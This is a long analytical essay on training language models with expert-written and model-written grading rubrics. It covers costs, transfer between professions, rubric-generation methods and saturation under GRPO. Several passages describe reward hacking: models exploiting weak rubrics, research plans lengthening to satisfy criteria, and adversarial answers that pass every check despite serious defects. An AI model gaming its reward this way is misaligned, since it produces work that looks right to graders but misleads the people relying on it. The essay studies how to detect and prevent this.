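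These counts are only a rough guide to what laboratories train on, because they leave out private tasks. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, but only 220 are public, according to *DAYJOB* (2026), a paper on another benchmark. Surge AI published 75 ComplexConstraints prompts and built a separate set of 1,000 for training. Mercor also left out benchmarks that frontier models have nearly mastered, limited the number from each job family, and included only those that test a model on doing work rather than giving advice. That last rule would exclude HealthBench's 5,000 medical conversations, which may be one reason healthcare appears to have so little coverage. Mercor says its list is incomplete and so understates coverage, by an amount it can't easily bound.

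The count can also overstate how much work the benchmarks cover. One of the lawyers' duties is to prepare, draft and review legal documents, including wills, patent applications, mortgages and leases, and five prompts can't represent all of that. Adding occupations is fairly easy. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks from the data company Snorkel AI that adds 36 occupations to GDPval's 44, with about two tasks for each new occupation.

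Thin coverage of all 10,500 duties would be affordable even if learning one duty never helped a model with another. A hundred rubrics for each duty, at $570 apiece (the earlier estimate for four hours of expert time), would cost about $600 million, or 6% of Anthropic's compute expense in the third quarter of 2026. A thousand for each would cost $6 billion. The number a laboratory needs depends on how much the work within a duty varies and how much the model learns from the other rubrics.

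### Two experiments with expert rubrics

Surge AI has published two detailed experiments on this kind of transfer. In June 2026, Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 900 of the 1,000 ComplexConstraints training prompts and kept the rest for testing. Business writing makes up 39% of the prompts and scheduling 22%, and the others cover tasks such as sorting data and making personal plans. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini graded the responses.

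Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, trained a much larger open model, GLM 4.6, to do customer support for CoreCraft, a simulated online shop that sells computer parts. The shop has more than 2,500 linked records, such as orders, warranties and support tickets, which the model works with through 23 software tools. They trained it on 1,000 tasks and held back 150. The model made 16 attempts at each training task in a single pass through the set. The reward for each attempt was the share of criteria it met, as with ComplexConstraints.

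| Training | Test | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexConstraints, Qwen3-4B | Held-out prompts, share of criteria met | 57.9% | 73.4% | 15.5 |
| | AdvancedIF, complex instructions | 28.2% | 36.6% | 8.4 |
| | MultiChallenge, long conversations | 41.1% | 51.2% | 10.1 |
| CoreCraft, GLM 4.6 | Held-out support tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% | 11.4 |
| | τ²-Bench Retail, customer service in another shop | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 |
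| | Toolathlon, long tasks in 32 programs | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 |
| | BFCL Parallel, several software calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 |
| | BFCL Simple, single software calls | 91.5% | 93.5% | 2.0 |

All rows except the first give the share of test items that the model passed. On the held-out ComplexConstraints prompts, the trained model met almost as many criteria as an untrained Qwen3 model about 60 times its size, which met 73.9%.

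Both models improved on tests designed by other organizations, some of which look quite different from the training. Every ComplexConstraints prompt is a single request, yet the largest gain came in conversations. The pass rate rose from 23.6% to 45.7% on the MultiChallenge items that test whether a model still follows an instruction given several turns earlier. Mehta and colleagues suggest that both tasks use the same skill, keeping track of many requirements, whether they arrive together or one at a time, which is plausible, though they haven't tested it.

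Toolathlon resembles the training set less than the other tests do. Its 108 tasks, such as managing servers and grading students' assignments, are unrelated to computer parts. After training, GLM 4.6 solved 19 of them on all three runs, up from 10, and took about 33 turns per task, up from 28. The CoreCraft researchers say the gains were broadest on tasks with a similar structure, which involve fetching data in several steps and respecting constraints. But they list scores by category only for the trained model, so readers can't see where it improved. The model remained weak at system monitoring, and the researchers think such skills may need their own environments.

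Surge AI sells expert rubrics, so it benefits from these results. The ComplexConstraints figures come from a single training run, and a rerun with another random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training, would give somewhat different figures. Mehta and colleagues therefore trust the rough size of each gain more than its exact value. The CoreCraft paper doesn't state how many times the researchers ran the training. Its 11.4 points amount to about 17 of the 150 held-out tasks.

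Neither experiment trained a second copy of the model on the same prompts with model-written rubrics, so the gains show that training on these tasks works, but not that the experts' criteria were the reason. The nearest comparison is with RIFL, an earlier project that combined hand-written prompts with model-written rubrics. It gained 6.7 points on AdvancedIF, compared with Surge AI's 8.4. RIFL used a different model and training method, and Mehta and colleagues call the comparison suggestive. The CoreCraft paper leaves a comparison with simplified rubrics and synthetic tasks to future work, along with any test of transfer between business domains.

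### From one profession to another

In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), from MIT, Microsoft Research and Johns Hopkins, tested whether medical training helps a model in other fields. They trained the open model Qwen3.6-27B on clinical tasks, then tested it on 550 hard legal and financial tasks from *PRBench*, graded with rubrics written by professionals. Its score rose from 18.9% to 25.5%, with gains of 5.6 points in law and 7.4 in finance. On ProfBench, a set of 40 report-writing tasks in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, its score rose from 34.5% to 42.5%.

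The gain in law and finance was a little under half the 14.2 points that the same training added on a medical benchmark, though this comparison is rough because the tests differ. Some of the gain in law and finance may come from fuller answers, since the medical benchmark deducts points for length and the other two don't. The model also used web search in both training and testing, so it may have become better at research in general.

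Language models wrote the medical tasks and rubrics in this experiment. Before training on a task, the system had a model try to score well with a useless answer, then repaired the rubric so that such answers would score poorly. Without those repairs, training added only 1.2 points on the legal and financial tasks, so transfer from medicine to those fields apparently depended heavily on the quality of the reward. If so, physicians' rubrics might transfer at least as well as the repaired ones, but it seems no published test has trained a model on physicians' rubrics and measured the result in law.

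By contrast, Mercor (2026) reports that the GLM 4.7 run Foody described, which used expert tasks in law, banking and consulting, also substantially improved the model's results in medicine. The medical test was the 100 primary-care cases in APEX, Mercor's older test. This is evidence that gains from training on expert-written tasks transfer between professions, though Mercor sells such tasks and the test is its own.

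An example from an earlier run suggests what may carry over. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes a task in which a lawyer must check whether a company's payments to its shareholders comply with tax law. The files include the payment schedule, the shareholder agreements and the relevant part of the tax code. Before training, GLM 4.6 treated the payments as matching the shareholders' stakes and wrote a polished memo that wrongly said the company had substantially complied. After training, it read the tax code over nine steps, wrote short programs to check the sums, and found that one shareholder had been overpaid.

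The untrained model was given the law and failed because it didn't check. A model that learns to check figures in tax files could plausibly check drug doses more carefully too. Tax files wouldn't teach it that correcting a patient's blood chemistry too fast is dangerous, but a large model's training data probably already included that fact, and if so, it may mostly need better habits. Transfer between fields should therefore be stronger where a model fails through carelessness than where it lacks knowledge.

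Training on tasks from a profession still improves a model's work in that profession. The same run used 874 expert tasks in law, banking and consulting. GLM 4.6 initially passed only 3.8% of a separate set of 480 tasks from these professions, and training nearly doubled its score. Its score in corporate law tripled. In June 2026, Applied Compute, the company that did Mercor's training, worked with the legal AI company Harvey on a newer model, GLM-5.1. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) reports that the share of Harvey's rubric criteria the model met rose from 85.3% to 91.3%, higher than for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. Both companies have products to promote, but the result suggests that models can still learn more about legal work after broad training.

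Smaller experiments also show partial transfer. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) trained three models on everyday chat with model-written rubrics, and all three improved on difficult health conversations graded by physicians' criteria. In *Rubric-Grounded RL*, training on rubrics drawn from scientific documents raised scores most on hard science questions and less on mathematics, which the paper attributes to the science questions being closer to the training.

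*FinEvo* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to build and debug financial spreadsheets, but the model improved most at filling in templates, which it hadn't practised. Its successes there rose from 16 to 29 of 97 tasks. The paper's explanation is that templates require the same understanding of how figures depend on one another. But successes on the other 200 tasks in the test rose only from 23 to 28, and that gain should have been larger if training had greatly improved the model's grasp of spreadsheets. The model may have been almost able to fill in many of the templates before training.

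Some of what a model learns may be tied to the software it practised with. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, trained one model on examples recorded in Claude Code, a program that lets a model use files and tools, and another on examples from a rival program, OpenClaw. On a set of long tasks run in Claude Code, the first model scored 24.2 and the second 16.1. The second model led by 6.2 points on a different benchmark run in OpenClaw. Both models learned by imitating successful attempts instead of by reinforcement learning, so the effect may differ in size with rubric rewards.

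### Reusing criteria

Even if a model's skills carry over poorly, an expert's work might serve many tasks. In an extreme example, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard trained a model to reword questions so that a search system finds the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewordings and explained their marks. The researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria, such as keeping the question's meaning and naming the important people and places. A judge then applied these criteria throughout training, which drew on 79,000 questions.

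The experiment used general-knowledge questions from the public Natural Questions dataset, although the paper presents the method as a solution for financial services. The search system put a document with the answer among its top three results for 71.9% of the original questions. Training with a reward based only on search results left that at 71.9%, and adding the expert criteria raised it to 74.0%. The paper's headline gain of 6% is relative to a cruder pass-or-fail reward, which did worse than leaving the questions unchanged. The study shows that a hundred expert judgments can slightly improve one narrow skill, but it provides no evidence about financial work.

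The expert criteria also helped the model adapt to a changed goal. The researchers trained models to get the answer into the top ten results, then tested them on the top three. The model trained only on search results lost 3.0 points compared with one trained for the top three, while the model also trained with the expert criteria lost less than half a point. This is likely because the criteria describe what makes a question good, which doesn't depend on how many results the system returns.

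Professional rubrics are more specific, but some of their criteria can be reused. *FinProBench* (2026), a test of AI in financial jobs, bases a standard for each role on real work documents and adds criteria for each task. It estimates that a new task can take 60 to 70% of its criteria from the role's standard. Reusing these criteria could cut the expert time for each rubric by more than half, unless the remaining criteria, which depend on the task's data and scenario, take the longest to write.

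Criteria transfer much less well between fields. *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) collected evaluation criteria from general tasks and used them to help a model write rubrics for HealthBench's medical questions. The model's rubrics matched the physicians' poorly, scoring about 17% on F1, a measure of overlap where 100% is a perfect match. Giving the model example rubrics from general tasks worked slightly worse than giving it only the question. The paper's explanation is that physicians work to different professional standards, and medical answers need more specific checks.

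The Tencent and Fudan project asks experts for less. A teacher, for example, describes how to mark a class test and explain the errors. Software then finds suitable public files and uses them to turn the description into many tasks with grading criteria. The project made 16,665 tasks in 40 fields this way, with about 22 criteria each. After training on the best attempts at these tasks, a Qwen model not yet trained to follow instructions improved from 45.5 to 73.6 on GDPval. A similar model already trained to follow instructions improved only from 79.4 to 82.4. The larger gain is therefore a poor guide to how much the method would improve a laboratory's finished model.

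### What a checklist leaves out

Some of the duties O*NET lists for lawyers fit rubrics better than others. A grader can check a contract, but it is harder to judge from a written record how well a lawyer advises clients, predicts how cases will turn out or supervises assistants. Across all the duties that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink had language models score, the worst obstacles to training were the variety of the work and the difficulty of verifying it. Data entry and payroll clerks ranked as the most trainable, while chief executives and musicians ranked low. These rankings are the models' opinions, not training results. Three models gave nearly the same ranking, but they could share the same misconceptions.

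A company's own procedures are easy to put into criteria if someone there writes them down, but the right answer differs between companies. Suppose one bank requires every loan memo to go to a credit committee and another lets a branch manager approve small loans. A criterion that enforces the first bank's rule would train a model to make mistakes at the second. A laboratory that sells one model to both can only reward it for finding and following the rules it is given. The Tencent and Fudan researchers acknowledge that their method, which relies on files they can obtain, is limited in proprietary or sensitive fields.

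Often nobody has written down the procedures for professional work, and experienced staff may not be able to state them. *FinProBench* recovers some unstated standards by studying finished work. Bansal and colleagues had experts judge examples and explain their marks, which is easier than listing rules from memory. Both methods capture only what someone can eventually put into words.

Taste is hard to capture in a rubric for a different reason. A poem can meet twenty criteria, such as avoiding alliteration, and still be dull, and a letter to an angry client can meet as many and still have the wrong tone. GDPval has experts compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which is which, so a grader can prefer one without saying why. A laboratory could train on such preferences, but it would then be using a reward model whose standards nobody can read. Professionals also disagree about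 taste, so a criterion turns one rubric writer's preference into a rule.

The quality of some work becomes clear only months or years later. A judge can check at once whether a loan memo calculates the borrower's debt ratio correctly and mentions the main risks. Whether the bank should have made the loan depends on whether the borrower repays. A laboratory could partly avoid this delay by having a model assess loans from ten years ago and rewarding it according to what happened. But banks have repayment records only for the loans they made, so if the model approved an applicant whom the bank had turned down, the laboratory couldn't tell whether the model was right.

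## Whether models can write the rubrics themselves

Even when a checklist captures a piece of work well, a professional may not need to write it. Greenblatt thinks models are already good at building training tasks, while Foody says a leading model might get half the criteria wrong when writing them for its own mistakes. Experts look largely replaceable when researchers train small models on expert-written and model-written rubrics, but hard to replace when researchers test how well each kind of rubric separates good answers from bad ones. Both can be true, because a rubric can be good enough to train a small model and still miss what makes a difficult answer right.

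### Training on each kind of rubric

Gunjal and colleagues compared several training signals on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The data came from HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, which has physicians' rubrics for every conversation. They trained the model on about 3,500 conversations and tested it on 1,000 others, using the physicians' criteria to grade the answers.

| Training signal | Score on the 1,000 test conversations |
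|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark from 1 to 10, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics in the last row scored 1.1 points higher than the physicians', but a second run could easily reverse the order, since Gunjal and colleagues report 37.2% elsewhere for what appears to be the same recipe that scored 35.9%. Even a tie is a good result for the model-written rubrics, because a test graded by physicians' criteria should favour training on physicians' criteria.

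An expert also contributed to the winning rubrics, through the reference answer. OpenAI's o3-mini was given that answer when it wrote the rubrics, so it only had to turn a good answer into a list of checks, which is much easier than working out what a good answer should contain. Without the reference answer in the bicarbonate case, a model might make the full 780 milliequivalents the Essential criterion. When o3-mini wrote the rubrics from the question alone, the trained model's score fell to about 32%.

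The benefit of a reference answer may depend on which model writes the rubric. Training with rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers brought the model to 34.2%, close to the result with physicians' rubrics. Rubrics from five other models brought it to between 31.1% and 32.7%. One of those five had seven billion parameters, no more than the model being trained.

The rubrics in the fourth row of the table, written without any expert, gave about three-quarters of the improvement that the physicians' rubrics gave over the 23.9% achieved with the judge's mark alone. But a small model can learn a lot from generic advice, such as telling a patient when to seek emergency care. A leading model already does most of that, so most of what it still has to learn may be in the remaining quarter. An experiment on a seven-billion-parameter model can't show whether that is true.

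In a later experiment, model-written rubrics clearly beat the physicians'. In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave one small model, Qwen3-4B, two sets of add-on parameters, one for answering questions and one for writing rubrics, and trained both together. The rubric writer earned a higher reward for criteria that spread out the scores of different attempts, covered different aspects of the answer, resembled the physicians' rubrics and helped the model revise its answers.

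On 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations, the original model earned 22.5% of the available points. Training on the physicians' rubrics raised this to 27.8%, and training on the rubrics that changed with the model raised it to 36.6%. A version that used no physicians' rubrics reached 34.0%.

However, the physicians' rubrics may not have had a fair test. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once, with four attempts per question and a single pass through the data. Training on the physicians' rubrics also made the model worse at following detailed instructions. The share of FollowBench prompts on which it met every requirement fell from 47.8% to 32.5%, which suggests that the settings were poorly suited to that run. The small model's four attempts may also have met the same few of the physicians' criteria, leaving GRPO no score differences to learn from. A model rewarded for writing rubrics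 that spread scores apart avoids this problem, whether or not its criteria are medically better.

The version without human rubrics fell almost as far on FollowBench, to 34.5%, while the version guided by the physicians' rubrics rose to 53.9%. In this experiment, the physicians' criteria seem to have been most useful for keeping the rubric writer from drifting. The small model also had help in both versions from the judge that applied its criteria, DeepSeek-V3.2, a much stronger model with more medical knowledge.

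### Choosing between two answers

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics without training a model on them. They collected 1,147 requests, each with two answers and a record of which one people preferred. For each request, two annotators separately wrote yes-or-no checks without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists. Each model judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often five of the models chose the preferred answer.

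| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from human rubric over its own, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so GPT-5.1's own criteria were hardly better than guessing. The errors came mainly from the criteria rather than from how the judges applied them. When two people graded 100 of the pairs, they chose correctly 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with rubrics from Gemini.

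One request in the set asks for Java code that converts any SQL database query into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database. The annotators considered this unrealistic, so their rubric requires the answer to say so and to define which queries it supports. The model's rubric accepts the request as written and requires a particular software library that the user never mentioned. With that rubric, the judge preferred an answer that falsely claimed to handle every query.

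Another user asks what 120,000 will grow to in 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric rewards an answer that asks for the rate, and the model's rubric rewards correct arithmetic on an invented rate. In both cases the model wrote sensible checks for the request as worded but missed the problem with it.

The gap was especially large on safety. Gemini 3 Flash chose the preferred answer in 25% of the safety pairs with its own criteria and in 91% with the human criteria. The models rarely wrote a criterion requiring the answer to refuse.

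Generating more rubrics didn't improve accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy slipped from 48.0% with four of its own rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed near 57%. Adding human checks raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 75.4% with two checks to 85.3% with eight. These results concern how many rubrics a judge uses for one pair of answers, so they don't show that each additional model-written training task would teach a model less.

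The gap of about 27 points is partly due to how Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs. They looked for cases in which the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident in tone, which helps explain why some judges without a rubric did worse than chance. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. The nine annotators were practitioners and doctoral students in computer science and related fields, and most of the requests concerned chat, coding and science, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence about physicians and lawyers.

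Rubrics this poor at choosing between two answers can still work nearly as well as physicians' rubrics in training, probably because a small model's attempts at a medical question differ in ordinary ways. For example, one attempt may mention a warning sign that another leaves out, which a generic criterion can detect. The pairs in *RubricBench* differ in ways that generic criteria miss. But training favours any answer that meets the criteria, even if it isn't good, so a model trained for long enough may start to produce the kind of misleading answer that Zhang and colleagues had to search for.

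### Testing a draft on real answers

Researchers have tried to fix weak criteria by testing a draft rubric on answers before training begins. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) introduced recursive rubric decomposition, which repeatedly splits broad criteria into narrower ones, removes those that favor worse answers or repeat others, and adjusts the weights so that overlapping criteria don't count too heavily.

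Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, describe a more elaborate procedure. They work at Handshake AI, the expert-data firm, which would gain from cheaper rubrics and also from a continuing need for experts. Their procedure has four steps:

1. **Draft.** A model, GPT-5.1 in most of their experiments, writes five rubrics for the task independently. It sees the task, some answers from a strong model and any material that experts have supplied.
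2. **Select.** A judge grades five answers from a strong model and three from a weak one against every criterion. If 80% of the strong model's answers meet a criterion and 20% of the weak model's do, the criterion has an edge of 0.6. A negative edge suggests that the criterion rewards worse answers. The draft with the highest average edge survives.
3. **Add.** The model takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts and adds any requirement of the task that the rubric lacks. It also writes deliberately bad answers that the rubric might miss, and an answer meant to meet every criterion. A reviewing model, which sees the task and the answer but not the rubric, lists defects and omissions, and these become new criteria.
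4. **Prune.** The procedure drops criteria with an edge below −0.10 and criteria that an evasive or weak answer could meet.

Tkachenko and colleagues then repeat the last two steps once.

In one HealthBench case, a user's friend has eaten peanuts, the friend's throat is swelling, and the user asks whether to "just take over the counter meds". The first draft of the rubric credited an answer for not describing antihistamines as adequate treatment. The procedure removed this criterion because it was too easy to meet, since an answer that didn't mention treatment would earn the credit.

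To measure the effect, the researchers had eight other models, some newer than GPT-5.1, answer the question. They then compared how the generated rubric and the physicians' rubric ranked the answers, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For the peanut case, the correlation rose from 0.61 for the first draft to 0.93 after one round of adding and pruning.

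The method did less well on most tasks. Across four benchmarks with expert rubrics, its average correlation was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for recursive rubric decomposition, the best competing method. Its correlation was highest, at 0.516, on the legal and financial tasks of *PRBench*, where the model also saw an expert's step-by-step reasoning. These correlations are modest, but two experts who wrote rubrics independently would not rank eight answers identically either. Without a measure of that disagreement, it is unclear how far the method falls short of an expert.

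An average draft reached 0.359, and choosing the best of five added only 0.005. The larger gains came from probing the rubric with bad and supposedly complete answers, from pruning, and from the second round. Pooling all five drafts without checking them gave 0.402, slightly better than recursive decomposition, but the resulting rubrics were about three times as long as the final ones. So extra model-written criteria can help rank ordinary answers, even though they did not help with the difficult pairs in *RubricBench*.

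*Rubricon* hardly helped on those difficult pairs either. Tkachenko and colleagues counted only pairs whose scores clearly differed, and its rubrics scored the preferred answer higher in 59.8% of them. The figure was 59.3% for a general-purpose agent that could choose how to write its rubrics. With human-written rubrics, most judges had scored the preferred answer higher more than 80% of the time, but that was measured on all the pairs.

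Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *RubricArmor* why probing rubrics with actual answers works. Their system writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, uses a second model to confirm the defect, and then repairs the rubric. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France gave full marks to an answer that placed Paris in Asia, because the rubric checked only the city's name.

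Across nine sets of answer pairs, rubrics from this method identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics from a simple prompt. The rate was 71.7% when the model only described possible defects and didn't write the bad answer. Models are apparently better at finding flaws in their own rubrics when they write answers that exploit those flaws than when they only reread the rubrics.

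Both teams then trained models on their rubrics. Yang and colleagues compared theirs with four other kinds of model-written rubric on general chat requests, and theirs was best in 13 of 15 comparisons. Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 500 others, again using the physicians' criteria. The model scored about 61% before training, 73.9% after training on *Rubricon* rubrics, and 70.8% after training on rubrics from recursive decomposition. With two other judges, the scores changed a lot, but *Rubricon*'s lead stayed close to three points.

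Neither comparison includes a model trained on expert rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues could easily have added one, since HealthBench has a physicians' rubric for every conversation. They trained on those rubrics to choose the experiment's settings, but left the results out of the comparison. Experts also contributed to both rubric sets in the comparison, because the model that wrote the rubrics could see a physician's answer to each question. The result therefore shows that careful checking improves model-written rubrics, but not whether they are as good as a physician's.

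Tkachenko and colleagues recommend always having experts review and improve the rubrics, which they say still saves an enormous amount of time. It would certainly save drafting time, but the reviewer has more to read, because *Rubricon* wrote an average of 39 criteria on *PRBench* tasks, compared with the experts' 17.

### What experts still contribute

Researchers at Meta used experts for a small part of the work, where mistakes would matter most. Experts working through Surge AI wrote all 1,645 prompts in *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a test of instruction following, each with a rubric of up to 20 criteria. The researchers considered human labelling impractical for training, so they used a small set of expert examples to teach a model to write rubrics. They also trained the judge on human gradings. This division suits instruction following because many of the criteria restate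 something in the prompt, whereas the writer of a medical rubric often has to supply facts that the prompt doesn't contain.

Expert examples have been less useful for professional tasks. RubricRAG finds existing rubrics for similar questions and shows them to the model as examples. Tkachenko and colleagues tried this with expert rubrics from the same benchmark and saw no improvement, perhaps because requirements differ so much between tasks.

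Small models trained to write rubrics haven't done well either. In Yang and colleagues' tests, three averaged 64% to 68%, while a general model with a simple prompt reached 70%. The small models did relatively well on difficult chat requests but poorly on mathematics and safety, which suggests that they had learned to write rubrics mainly for the kinds of request they were trained on. The general model may also have been more capable.

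Experts' finished work may be a better source of criteria than the rubrics they write. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) took its criteria from published research. One model read a paper and described the problem it addressed, along with 15 features of a good research plan for that problem. A second model kept the best ten. This produced 6,872 training tasks from machine learning papers alone, without new work by the scientists.

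They then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research plans, with a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. At first the plans grew much longer, because a longer plan is more likely to mention whatever a criterion asks for. The researchers then penalized plans over a set length. Machine learning experts spent 225 hours evaluating the results and preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the research goals.

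They also approved 84% of the rubric material the models extracted. For the expert-written criteria in *PRBench*, the comparable figure was 93.9%. The comparison is rough because the tasks and questions differed, but if it holds, a model working from an expert's paper writes two to three times as many doubtful criteria as an expert does.

The method needs published work that explains how its authors solved a problem. Scientists publish plenty of it, but banks and law firms publish little.

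Models can therefore already do much of the drafting. They can turn a good answer into separate checks, make sure a rubric covers what the prompt asks for, and find bad answers that would pass. Some of the work that experts now do may not be necessary. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their model-written rubrics, the trained model scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% with the labels. That is one small result, but it raises doubts about paying experts to choose between similar weights, such as 7 and 8.

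Warnings about common mistakes are harder to automate. Removing the model-written Pitfall criteria left the score at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that these criteria were too vague to penalize real mistakes, because predicting such mistakes takes experience. A physician who has watched trainees correct a patient's blood chemistry too fast knows to warn against it. Systems that write bad answers on purpose may help somewhat, but they can find only the defects that a model recognizes.

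Experts still supply correct answers to questions that the model gets wrong, and notice when a request has a hidden problem. Someone who knows the field has to decide whether a finished rubric is right, and should also check the test used to compare methods. This work takes fewer hours than writing every criterion by hand, but it requires more skill, so the price per hour could rise as models take over the drafting.

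Rubrics would also be harder to write if they covered the steps of an attempt as well as its result. Chen and colleagues list several methods that grade the steps, including AdaRubric, which scores them on separate dimensions. If a task took hundreds of steps, a professional could hardly write a check for each one, so a model would have to write most of the checks.

To find out how much experts still add, a laboratory could train the same model on the same professional tasks with rubrics from four sources: professionals, a model alone, a model that sees a professional's reference answer, and a model whose rubrics a professional then reviews. It would need several runs of each, because differences of one or two points can arise by chance. It should also repeat the comparison with the same budget for each source. Model-written rubrics cost so little that the same money could cover many more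 tasks, which might make up for lower quality.

The final test shouldn't use a rubric, since one based on experts' criteria may favour models trained on similar criteria. Instead, professionals who hadn't worked on the training tasks could compare the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The model in training would also have to be about as strong as the model writing the rubrics, because Foody's objection concerns leading models that write criteria for their own mistakes. Experiments on models with four to nine billion parameters can't test that objection.

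At the earlier estimate of $570 each, 1,000 professional rubrics would cost about $570,000. Foody estimated that the compute for one training run on a large open model costs about $500,000, so three runs for each of the four sources would cost about $6 million, well within a laboratory's budget.

If the model's own rubrics did as well as the professionals' in that experiment, laboratories could stop buying rubrics for similar work. If the model's rubrics did as well only with the help of a reference answer, laboratories would buy answers instead of rubrics, for as long as experts' answers were better than the model's. If the professionals' lead grew as the model in training got stronger, Foody would be right that better models need better experts.

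## How long a rubric lasts once a model trains on it

A rubric becomes less useful as a model trains on it, either because the model gets so good at the task that all its attempts earn the same reward (saturation) or because it learns to exploit the rubric (reward hacking). The lab then needs a replacement, so the cost of expert work depends on both the rubric's price and how many training runs it can serve.

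### When the attempts stop differing

GRPO trains a model on differences between its attempts at the same task. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted a model to succeed at a task at least 2 to 3% of the time before training on it. Once the success rate reaches about 70%, a developer might replace the task with harder ones.

The lower threshold follows from the chance that a group of attempts contains a success. If the model passes a task 2% of the time, a group of 64 attempts contains at least one success about 73% of the time. A group of 16, the number DeepSeek used, contains one only 28% of the time, and the model learns nothing from groups without one.

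The upper threshold is more of a judgment. At a 70% pass rate, all 16 attempts in a group would succeed only about once in 300 groups, so the task still produces a signal almost every time. It is probably dropped because the model would learn more from the same compute on a harder task. At a 99% pass rate, about 85% of groups would produce no signal. One interviewee suggested buying a mixture of tasks that the model always fails, passes 5% of the time and passes 30% of the time, because the impossible ones become learnable as training proceeds.

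These thresholds suit tasks graded only pass or fail. When each criterion is scored separately, a model can start learning from a task much earlier. Mehta and colleagues compare an attempt that meets 28 of 30 criteria with one that meets 15. Both fail under all-or-nothing grading, but with partial credit the first earns almost twice the reward. A model with an even chance of meeting each of 20 criteria would meet all of them about once in a million attempts, but most attempts would meet between 6 and 14, which gives GRPO a range of scores to compare.

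Partial credit doesn't help once every attempt meets every criterion. The judge's mistakes can do the most harm just before that point, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which is then small. If all 16 attempts deserve full marks and the judge wrongly fails one on a single criterion, that attempt gets an advantage of −3.9 and the others get +0.26, however small the criterion's weight. The update then pushes the model away from a good answer.

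### How quickly models catch up with expert tests

Scores on expert-written tests show how fast new rubrics of a given difficulty become too easy. ComplexConstraints counts a prompt as passed only if the answer meets every criterion. On 3 June 2026, the best model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 40.4%. Scores had risen quickly between versions of the same model, from 1.8% to 26.7% for DeepSeek, from 18.7% to 34.0% for Moonshot's Kimi, and from 4.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 38.7% for GPT-5.5. Other models scored well above GPT-5.4 at the time, so its result may have been unusually low.

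Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* lists scores on a newer and harder OpenAI benchmark for clinicians' questions. LLM Reference, another benchmark tracker, has more recent scores for two of OpenAI's medical tests.

| Test | Model | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexConstraints | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | June 2026 |
| HealthBench, hard conversations | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.1 | June 2026 |
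| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | May 2026 |
| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | July 2026 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians, which runs on GPT-5.4, had already scored 59 on HealthBench Professional. Most of the 12-point gain was therefore possible without a new model, and a rising score doesn't by itself show that training has used up the rubrics. The HealthBench figures also use OpenAI's length adjustment, and LLM Reference warns that they can't be compared with the scores Anthropic reports.

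All these models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the tests may now be closer to saturation than the table suggests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test.

The strict grading of ComplexConstraints, which requires a response to meet every criterion, also makes its rubrics look more useful for further training than they are. With 20 criteria and independent errors, a model that met 95.6% of the criteria would pass about 40% of the prompts. If the errors cluster in a few prompts, the share of criteria met could be much lower at the same pass rate. But a laboratory that saw only the pass rate could easily overestimate how much its model had left to learn from each criterion.

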